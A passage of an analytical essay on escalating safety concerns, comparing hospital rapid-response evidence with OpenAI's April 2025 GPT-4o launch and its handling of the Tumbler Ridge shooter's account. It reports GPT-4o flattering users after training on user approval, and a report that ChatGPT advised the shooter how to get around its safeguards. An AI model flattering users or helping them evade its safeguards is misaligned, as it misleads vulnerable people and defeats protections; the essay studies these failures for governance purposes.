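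Missed calls would reduce the benefit of even a very effective team. Suppose a call prevents a third of the bad outcomes among the patients who get one (an invented figure). If staff call for 30 percent of the patients in danger, the hospital's total falls by 0.3 × 1/3, or a tenth, compared with a hospital where nobody calls. In MERIT, the primary outcome was about 9 percent lower in the hospitals with teams, a difference too small for the trial to distinguish from no difference. The result is therefore equally consistent with a good team that staff seldom call and with a useless team.

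An appraisal in the Canadian journal CMAJ, *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, raised both the missed calls and the possibility that 23 hospitals were too few. Hospitals differ a lot, so a trial that randomises hospitals cannot make up for having too few of them by counting more patients in each.

*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports that fewer surgical patients died in the long term after a single hospital introduced a team. Staff there had 12 months of preparation, compared with four in MERIT. The "dose" of calls was also higher, at 48.7 per 1,000 patients compared with 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in MERIT. But the two rates are not really comparable, because patients recovering from major surgery presumably need a team more often than the average admission does.

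Later work has not settled the question. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* summarises a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review screened nearly 5,000 studies of outreach teams and found only two randomised trials: MERIT and a trial by Priestley and colleagues, in which a round-the-clock, nurse-led service reduced deaths in hospital. Cochrane judged the overall evidence inconclusive. When the Netherlands introduced rapid response systems nationwide, a combined measure that included cardiac arrests improved, but the study was not randomised.

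Studies without randomisation can also make rapid response teams look worse than they are. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* (Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues, 2025) cites Swedish data on nearly 13,000 patients whose hearts stopped in hospital. Those a rapid response team had seen were less likely to be alive 30 days later. Staff call the teams to the sickest patients, and in a small subgroup the calls had often come late, so the data don't show that the teams caused deaths.

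The randomised evidence is therefore much stronger for the effect on calls than for the effect on deaths. Hospitals can get staff to call for help more often by giving them criteria, training and a team to call, but more than twenty years after MERIT began reporting, it is still unclear how many lives this saves.

### Why staff don't call

Researchers use the term "afferent limb failure" when staff do not call for help even though a patient meets the criteria. The afferent limb is the part of the system that carries the signal in. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* divides afferent limb failure into failures to detect a bad reading, to record it and to act on it, and also includes late calls.

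*Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) examined 285 calls to the emergency team at a Portuguese hospital and found that staff had at first failed to call in 22.1 percent of cases. The sample excluded patients for whom nobody ever called, so the full rate of failure was probably higher. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) mentions a study of serious adverse events in which staff had strictly followed the escalation protocol in 8 percent of cases.

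O'Neill and colleagues pooled 18 interview and observation studies from seven countries, with 599 participants, to find out why staff fail to call for help. One reason was the way emergency teams treated callers. In eight of the studies, staff described responders who were dismissive or rude, or who asked whether the call had been necessary. Nurses said that colleagues treated this way did not want to call again. In one Australian hospital, staff carried cards listing worry as a valid reason to call, but a nurse there said that people were still afraid of being told off.

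Under the system, the patient's own doctor can no longer block a call, but nurses still have to work with that doctor the next day. A staff member at an American hospital recalled doctors shouting "how dare you call a rapid response on my patient", though they thought this had become less common as doctors got used to the system. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that some nurses feel unsure about calling before they have contacted the treating doctor, which restores the step the system was meant to remove.

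Many others doubted themselves, wondering whether they were overreacting, whether they could cope alone, or whether the patient was sick enough yet. Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed six nurses at a teaching hospital in Ontario and described their main theme as the "self-imposed complexity" of deciding to call. The sample is very small, but the phrase fits the larger body of interviews well. The hospital has already decided when a call is justified, but the nurse decides again, this time also considering how colleagues are likely to react. Overconfidence can have the same effect. In five of the studies that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed, staff trusted their own judgement over the score.

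Fear and deference are familiar from the research on employee silence. Some of the other reasons are more practical:

- Wards were short of staff, or nurses thought the emergency team was too busy.
- Staff did not know the rules, or the rules did not make clear whom to call and when.
- The standard limits did not suit some patients. People with chronic lung disease can have readings outside the normal range all the time, so they set off the score constantly and some staff learned to ignore it.

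The study counts show how widely a complaint is reported but don't measure how many calls it prevents. So it is hard to tell whether a hospital would gain more from politer responders or from better limits for patients with lung disease.

Healthcare assistants also described telling a senior colleague that a patient was getting worse, seeing nothing happen, and then being blamed when the patient collapsed. Some assistant-grade nurses in Singapore wanted the chart to record that they had informed the nurse in charge. A record of who was told, and when, would protect the junior person and make it harder for the senior one to ignore the warning.

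### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills died of sepsis in an English hospital in 2021, aged 13. The BBC's *Mother behind Martha's Rule shares scheme's early success* reports that an inquest found a change in her care could have prevented her death. Her mother, Merope Mills, campaigned for families to be able to get a second team to review a patient. The resulting scheme, Martha's Rule, has three parts. Staff ask patients at least daily how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Staff who think colleagues are not responding to a deteriorating patient can ask a different team for a review at any time. Patients, families and carers can ask for the same review by telephone.

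The scheme now covers acute hospitals across England. By July 2026 people had made more than 19,000 calls since September 2024, including a record 1,678 in July alone, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The most recent detailed breakdown, in NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), stops at the end of March:

| Who called | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration | Share |
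|---|---|---|---|
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for instance to intensive care or a specialist ward. Another 1,930 led to some other change in treatment, such as scans, antibiotics or fluids, and 1,832 led only to advice. Most of the remaining 9,145 calls concerned other clinical matters or poor communication. Those callers may have had good reason to ring the emergency line, but the ward should have dealt with their problems.

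Staff at the 216 hospital sites that sent in usable figures made only 156 calls in March 2026, an average of less than one per site. As with Edmondson's drug errors, a low count is ambiguous. Staff may rarely need the line because they have other ways of getting help, or they may be as reluctant to use it as the nurses in the interviews were to call an emergency team.

NHS England also compared the calls with patients' early warning scores. Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. In 81 percent of these, the score alone would not have triggered a review. Yet 69 percent of the calls in that group led to a transfer or another change in treatment, compared with 82 percent of the rest. This is decent evidence that people at the bedside notice things the standard measurements miss. The 81 percent is not the share of all deteriorating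 patients whom the scores miss, because when a score does trigger a review, a doctor usually comes and nobody needs to ring the helpline.

NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha's Rule in first 16 months* (2026) presented the scheme as "saving lives". This may well be true, since some of these patients were very ill and got urgent treatment after a call, but the figures cannot establish it because they include no comparable patients without access to the scheme. Without a call, a ward team might have ordered the same scan an hour later. Some of the changes in treatment may have made no difference to the patient, and 57 of them were moves to end-of-life care. The data also do not count patients who deteriorated without anyone calling. The rise in monthly calls, from 248 in the first month to 1,180 in March 2026, partly reflects the growth in sites from 147 to 221.

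MERIT is a good reason for caution about judging these systems by calls and treatments alone. If its hospitals had published only their calls and what the teams did at the bedside, the public would have seen calls nearly triple and many patients receive urgent treatment. The comparison with control hospitals showed that the benefit was too small or too uncertain to detect. England began a three-year evaluation of Martha's Rule in July 2026, but it is mainly about how hospitals put the scheme into practice. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts produced only 69 calls in about six months, far too few to show an effect on deaths.

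### What an AI company could borrow

The hospital model depends on measurements that AI companies mostly lack. Nurses take vital signs several times a day, doctors broadly agree on what a dangerous blood pressure is, and a patient in danger usually recovers or gets worse within days. Many harms that worry AI company staff are rare, slow to appear and open to dispute. People may disagree about whether a chatbot's behaviour is harmful, or whether it caused what a user later did. The MERIT trial followed events that happened to five or six patients per thousand, but it was still probably too small. A company that releases a few major models a year could never run a similar trial to see whether its escalation structure prevents disasters.

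A false alarm can also do more harm at an AI company than in a hospital. An unnecessary call takes up part of a medical team's shift, but an unnecessary launch delay can harm a company far more, and the people deciding whether to listen may be the ones who bear that harm. A company could therefore let any employee trigger a prompt review by people outside the product team on worry alone, but require stronger grounds to delay the release. The helpline figures give some support for accepting worry as grounds for a review, since so many useful calls concerned patients whose scores looked acceptable.

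Giving staff the right to call for help is not enough. Nurses had written criteria for calling, a telephone number and a team that was supposed to come, and many still hesitated. An engineer with a vague doubt about a model has less to point to and would probably hesitate more. Automatic stop rules avoid that hesitation, but only for dangers that somebody has thought to measure. For other dangers, the first reviewers to respond strongly influence whether anyone calls them again.

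Companies could also copy the way MERIT's investigators looked for missed calls, which was to start from the patients who had met the criteria and check how many had got a call. A company that writes down its triggers in advance, such as a test score or a type of user report, could go back through its records every few months, find each case that met a trigger, and count how many reached somebody with the authority to act. Although this would not show whether the structure prevents harm, it would show how often the structure goes unused when a trigger is met, which a count of the concerns staff raised cannot show.

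## GPT-4o in April 2025: testers' doubts against favourable metrics

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them even when this was inaccurate or bad for them.

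In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, described the testers' doubts and the decision to launch anyway.

### The update and the checks

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a thumbs-up can reward flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting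 sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the release for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful, and ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions. A version that staff called HH won.

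| Check before launch | What it looked at | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best-scoring candidates |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
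| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | How the model felt in extended use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. Its members found HH too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users in the trial had liked the model, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI wrote "we decided" without naming anyone. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report who gave the final approval. By contrast, NASA's records show that Michael Griffin personally decided to launch STS-121 over two officials' objections.

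The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, Fortune reported. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

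### Where the warning failed

The testers described a problem, and the people deciding on the launch knew about it. No published account suggests that fear kept testers quiet. The process failed at the fifth step between a warning and a decision, where the decision owner judges the concern against a threshold. OpenAI had not settled in advance how much a tester's judgement should count when the metrics were good. Its blocking evaluations dealt mainly with malicious users, and its launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy.

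OpenAI already considered sycophancy a fault. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, said the assistant should help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Staff were working on tests for sycophancy but had not finished them. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022.

On the day of OpenAI's second account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That seems right, and the A/B tests were an especially poor reason to dismiss the testers' doubts. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked, then tested it by asking whether users liked it. If flattery raises approval, a sycophantic model should do well on both. User approval also does not guarantee better answers. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off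 Google* (ziyunli) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning.

How badly the process failed depends partly on what the testers told their colleagues. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true, since colleagues can discuss a problem without formally objecting to a launch. If the team had already identified the problem, someone could have tested for it before the release. The decision to go ahead is easier to understand if all anyone heard was that HH felt off.

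In March, Altman and other leaders had already received a wave of emails from people outside the company who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman passed the emails on to several deputies to investigate. They pointed to the same kind of behaviour that bothered the testers, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that anyone considered the emails when deciding whether to release HH.

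### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its second account, OpenAI announced several changes:

- Its safety review would formally treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch.
- It would block launches on indirect measurements or qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests looked good.
- Spot checks by experts would count for more in the final decision.
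- Evaluations for sycophancy would become part of the launch process.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback, in an "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first two directly address what went wrong in April, but OpenAI did not say who would weigh the testers' doubts, how serious a doubt had to be, or whether the testers would get an answer. A company can "formally consider" doubts and still base every decision on favourable metrics.

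The rollback, which restored a late-March version called GG, was only a partial remedy. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reports that GG was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. This suggests that OpenAI had taken the behaviour seriously, though it could have improved the model without changing how it decides on launches. Users then complained that GPT-5 was colder, which put pressure on OpenAI in the opposite direction. In October, according to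 Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A growth target doesn't breach the promises made in May, but daily return was one of the measures on which HH had won.

In 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, citing the model's results in alignment tests. This shows that a model's behaviour can stop a release, but we can't tell from this case whether a tester's unmeasured doubt could do the same.

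Court filings also make allegations about the original GPT-4o launch in May 2024. Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over their son Adam's death by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the release of HH. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could launch a day before a Google event, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats both allegations. No court has yet ruled on whether they are true. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported on 1 December 2026 that the families were still pursuing their cases, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits.

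Even if the Raines are right about May 2024, their account cannot show whether OpenAI kept promises it made a year later. A subpoena that 42 state attorneys general served on the company on 12 June 2026 may produce better evidence. It demands records on sycophancy, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

The Raines' complaint also cites results for GPT-4o from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5. On a test of requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 percent with single prompts but 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns. The second test may have been harder in other ways too, but anyone who saw only the first score would have had no reason to worry about long conversations.

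### The case for trusting the numbers

OpenAI's decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Testers who have spent years shaping a chatbot's voice may dislike a change that most users would welcome. The public hears about testers' doubts mainly when they turn out to be right. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year to May 2025, but it has not published how often testers objected to a version that then caused no trouble.

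A rule that any tester's doubt blocks a launch would be unworkable. Suppose 20 people test each update, and each has a 10 percent chance of feeling that something is off about a good one. If their judgements are independent, at least one tester would object to about 88 percent of good updates (1 − 0.9²⁰). The company would block all of these, including some that made the model safer. Testers might also start keeping minor doubts to themselves to avoid causing a delay.

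A company can also undo a chatbot update, unlike a shuttle launch. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it writes that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. But some users may act on bad advice before the rollback, and it is difficult to withdraw a model that people have grown attached to. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, a strong backlash led it to quickly restore access for paying users. It retired the model in February 2026, partly because it had found the potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people briefed on the decision who spoke to the Journal.

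Testers can be wrong most of the time and still deserve a response. Suppose (all these numbers are invented) that 5 percent of candidate updates are seriously sycophantic, and that testers object to 60 percent of those and to 20 percent of the rest. Suppose also that 80 percent of sycophantic updates do well in A/B tests, because people enjoy flattery, compared with 50 percent of the others. If the objections and the test results are otherwise independent, the chance that an update is sycophantic, given an objection and a good A/B result, is:

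(0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.20

The testers' objection alone raises the chance of a serious fault from 5 to about 14 percent, and the good A/B result raises it further, to 20 percent. So the testers are probably mistaken, but a 20 percent risk easily justifies a few days of checking before a release to 500 million people.

### Between ignoring a doubt and obeying it

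The simplest remedy is for whoever approves the release to answer each doubt in writing before launch. The approver would record the doubt, the evidence that bears on it and the reason for going ahead, then sign the answer and send it to the tester. NASA's formal dissent process creates a similar record. For HH, an honest approver would have had to write that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and that the A/B tests measured only whether people liked and used the model. Writing that down might have been enough to change the decision. But such answers can easily become boilerplate under deadline pressure, so a doubt shared by several testers, or by the team responsible for the model's tone, should require more than a written answer.

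The obvious next step is a short targeted test. The testers would turn their impression into a prediction, for example that HH praises bad ideas more often than GG, the current model. Staff could then give both models the same 200 prompts in which a good answer has to disagree with the user, and have graders who don't know which model wrote each reply count how often each gives in. If GG gave in 20 percent of the time and HH 40 percent, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The test should also set a fixed limit for an acceptable score, because GG was already sycophantic and a comparison with it alone would have made HH look better than it was. Some of the prompts should be long conversations, because GPT-4o's self-harm score fell so much when the test had several turns.

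OpenAI's alpha phase could also help if the company reads what the volunteers write rather than just counting their ratings. But people who volunteer to try a new chatbot may not resemble the users whom flattery harms most.

Companies could also record every doubt and what became of it. After a year or two, they would know which kinds of doubt tend to be right and could set their threshold for acting on them accordingly. The record would need results from targeted tests, because a company that blocks an update without running such tests never finds out whether the doubt was justified.

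All of these remedies need a default rule for doubts still unresolved on launch day. For a routine chatbot update, the launch could wait up to a week for the answer or the test, or longer if the decision owner extends the delay. One vague impression could then briefly delay a release, and anyone who wanted to launch sooner would have a reason to get the test done.

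## Tumbler Ridge: OpenAI's decision not to alert police

In June 2025, two months after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI staff had to judge a danger from a ChatGPT user rather than from the model. The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees discussed telling the police, but OpenAI banned her account and did not report her. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had a threshold for reporting users to the police, whereas it had not settled how much a tester's doubt should count in the GPT-4o case. The dispute is about where that threshold lay and who applied it.

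### The ban, the attack and the disclosures

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), described the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, on 26 February 2026. O'Leary wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 for breaking the rules but did not refer the user because, O'Leary wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

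The Wall Street Journal had first reported the story a few days earlier, with details from inside the company. According to The Decoder's summary, Van Rootselaar described the scenarios over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police.

After the ban, the shooter opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. O'Leary wrote that the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

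Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. About two dozen other people were hurt. According to Particle News, British Columbia's government says that OpenAI did not mention the flagged chats when the two met the day after the attack, and that the company asked for a police contact a day later. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed OpenAI had contacted them after the attack. In an April letter to the town, Sam Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account.

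### Who overruled whom

OpenAI, the Journal's sources and the people suing the company agree that staff considered a referral to police and that OpenAI did not make one. They disagree about much of what happened in between.

| Question | OpenAI | Wall Street Journal | Plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious did the chats look? | They broke the rules but showed no credible and imminent planning | They described gun violence over several days | Investigators saw a credible threat to real people |
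| What did staff want? | Reviewers considered a referral | About a dozen employees debated one | Investigators recommended telling the RCMP |
| Who decided? | Chris Lehane, head of global affairs, was not involved | Company leaders, in most summaries of the report | The global affairs team, with Altman's approval |

Summaries of the Journal's report differ on who made the decision. Mother Jones (2026) and The Decoder attribute it to leaders or management, while Fortune (2026) wrote that the group of staff itself decided not to alert the authorities.

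The most specific accusation comes from 30 people who were at the school and sued on 2 September 2026. Bond (2026) describes their complaints for NPR in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended alerting the RCMP and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled it. One plaintiff, a teacher, alleges that the decision was made by Lehane "or by someone in his chain of command". She alleges this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand.

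Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. In the passages Bond quotes, he did not say who had made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended a referral, so his denial could be true even if somebody other than Lehane overruled them. British Columbia alleges in its own lawsuit that Altman and other leaders did so, but the suit relies on the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). It therefore adds little independent evidence.

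An executive may have good reason to overrule investigators, since people who look for threats all day may give too little weight to the privacy of harmless users. The refusal should be judged by whether the person who made it had read the chats, applied the company's test and recorded the reasons. If the plaintiffs are right that concern for OpenAI's image decided the matter, OpenAI did not use its published threshold. OpenAI has a general channel for staff concerns, but the accounts of June 2025 don't mention an investigator using it to appeal.

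### The lawsuits

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. They accuse the company of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting, and they also blame GPT-4o's behaviour (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty plaintiffs, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in September. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed their suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

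All these cases are in federal court in San Francisco. Proctor's *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI argued in September that they belonged in British Columbia. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chats entirely sealed but allowed narrow redactions, including for guidance on making weapons. On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits on a different ground, that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI argues that a psychotherapist may have to warn others when a patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person", but that OpenAI is not in that position.

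In the same filing, OpenAI defended ChatGPT, saying it had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Mother Jones has reported much worse exchanges, including one in which ChatGPT advised her on how to get around its safeguards. Even if OpenAI's figures are right, they are awkward for the company, because monitoring should bring a user who is refused hundreds of times to a reviewer's attention. It is unclear how many of the refusals concerned violence or came after the ban.

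No court has decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty or whether the plaintiffs' account of the internal debate is true. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports that the newly public filings quote the chats and describe internal warnings. Internal messages from June 2025 would be better evidence than either side's description of them.

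### "Credible and imminent"

The test OpenAI applied in June 2025 required a threat to be both credible, meaning the person may really carry it out, and imminent, meaning they may do so soon. O'Leary's description of the later changes suggests that reviewers had in effect looked for a target, a means and a time. Many people planning violence will never type all three into a chatbot.

The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who concluded in June that no attack was imminent may have been correct. The weakness was in how OpenAI responded to a danger that might be credible but had no date. It banned the user, which stopped her from using that account but also ended the company's view of what she was thinking and made the case look closed. A nurse who decides that a patient doesn't yet need the emergency team will take the patient's pulse again in a few hours. OpenAI could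 have scheduled a similar check, such as searching for new accounts a month later and reviewing the case again if it found one.

OpenAI has since loosened the test. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that the criteria can be met even if a user does not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that under the revised protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police if the company discovered it today.

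O'Leary wrote in a letter on 26 February, 16 days after the shooting, that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine its criteria for referring accounts to police "several months ago". Unless she was using the phrase loosely, that work began before the attack. Her letter does not mention any review of accounts that staff had declined to refer under the old criteria. Such a review would have been a small task compared with monitoring hundreds of millions of users, and it might have led staff to reconsider this account before the shooting. Whenever a company lowers a safety threshold, it should apply the new test to cases it recently declined to refer.

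### What OpenAI does now

In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, OpenAI described its current process:

1. Automated systems scan conversations and accounts for signs of harmful activity.
2. Trained reviewers read what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation. They can dismiss the case, find a violation that leads to a ban, or escalate it.
3. Investigators examine a small number of serious cases in more depth and rate the risk against structured criteria, with help from outside their own team in difficult cases.
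4. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

An earlier OpenAI statement, as paraphrased by Gizmodo, said that reviewers "can" report an imminent threat. The April wording, "we notify law enforcement", is closer to a duty, but the threat must still be "imminent". OpenAI doesn't say who is responsible for the decision, how soon it must be made, or how a reviewer can challenge a decision not to report. It also doesn't say what happens to cases that remain worrying but don't meet the test.

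Some newer measures may fill part of that gap. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user is fixated on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such endings. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has since July alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) quotes Judge Corley's ruling, which noted that Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor. An alert to her mother might have been worth trying, but it would have required a linked account, and OpenAI did not offer parental controls until the autumn of 2025.

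The October announcement also gave OpenAI's first notable figure on the subject, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. If each concerned a different person, that is about one for every 2.5 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. The *Trust & transparency* page on OpenAI's website lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, but these are not the company's own referrals.

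OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI has not committed to including specific metrics, and a total number of referrals would not be very informative. A rise from 200 to 400, for example, could mean that OpenAI was catching more dangerous people, reporting more harmless ones, or serving more users.

### Where a threshold should lie

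A simple rule helps to show what is at stake in choosing a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a user will carry out an attack if nobody intervenes. Let F be the cost of a wrong referral, meaning the harm done by reporting someone who would never have attacked anyone, and let M be the cost of a missed attack. Suppose for now that a referral always prevents the attack. Staying silent then has an expected cost of *p*M, and making a referral has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)F. OpenAI should refer the user if

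*p*M > (1 − *p*)F, which rearranges to *p* > F / (F + M).

If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong referral, the threshold for referral is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. A company that waits until an attack is 10 percent likely treats a missed attack as only nine times as bad as a wrong referral, which is very hard to defend when the attack could kill eight people. Read literally, "credible and imminent" seems to require a probability of at least 10 percent, so the formula gives a strong reason to think the old test was too strict.

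However, attackers are so rare that a lower threshold also catches many harmless people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the automated systems flag a million users a year for violent content and that ten of them will attack someone. A strict test might pick out four of the ten along with about 100 harmless users, while a looser test picks out eight along with about 5,000.

| | Attackers referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are attackers |
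|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test | 4 | about 100 | 3.8% |
| Looser test | 8 | about 5,000 | 0.16% |
| Extra referrals from loosening the test | 4 | about 4,900 | 0.08% |

If the threshold is 0.1 percent, the looser test is not justified, because only 0.08 percent of the extra referrals it produces are attackers. The overall rates for the two tests, 3.8 and 0.16 percent, are both above the threshold, but they don't show the effect of loosening the test. Doing so prevents four attacks and adds 4,900 wrong referrals, and a 0.1 percent threshold treats four attacks as being as bad as only 4,000 wrong referrals. If a missed attack is instead 10,000 times as bad as a wrong referral, the looser test is clearly better. Reasonable people could hold either view, and the answer depends heavily on which they choose.

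Referrals also don't always prevent attacks, because the police may lack grounds to act or may visit once and leave. If a referral prevents an attack with probability *e*, the threshold becomes F / (F + *e*M). With *e* at one half and M at 1,000 times F, the threshold doubles to about 0.2 percent, so even the looser test's average of 0.16 percent falls below it.

The same formula justifies milder measures for weaker suspicions. Suppose an unnecessary alert to a parent does a fiftieth of the harm of an unnecessary police referral, and a justified alert prevents one attack in four. With M still at 1,000 times F, the alert is worth sending once the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.008 percent, or 1 in 12,500. A company that can only ban an account or call the police has no suitable response for most people whose apparent risk falls between those two measures.

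Reviewers cannot tell from a chat log that a user has a 0.1 percent chance of carrying out an attack, and attacks are too rare for them to learn to distinguish a 1-in-500 risk from a 1-in-5,000 risk. The formula therefore cannot decide individual cases, but using it requires a company to state how many harmless people it is willing to report to stop one attack. The "credible and imminent" standard does not specify that number.

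### The case against reporting more people

The privacy objection is mainly about the 4,900 extra people in the table. Novelists, gamers, frightened people and people with unwanted violent thoughts write about violence, and OpenAI says that users raise it in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts. A wrong referral may bring armed officers to one of these people's doors, which is especially dangerous for somebody in a mental health crisis. It may also give a teenager a police record that lasts into adulthood.

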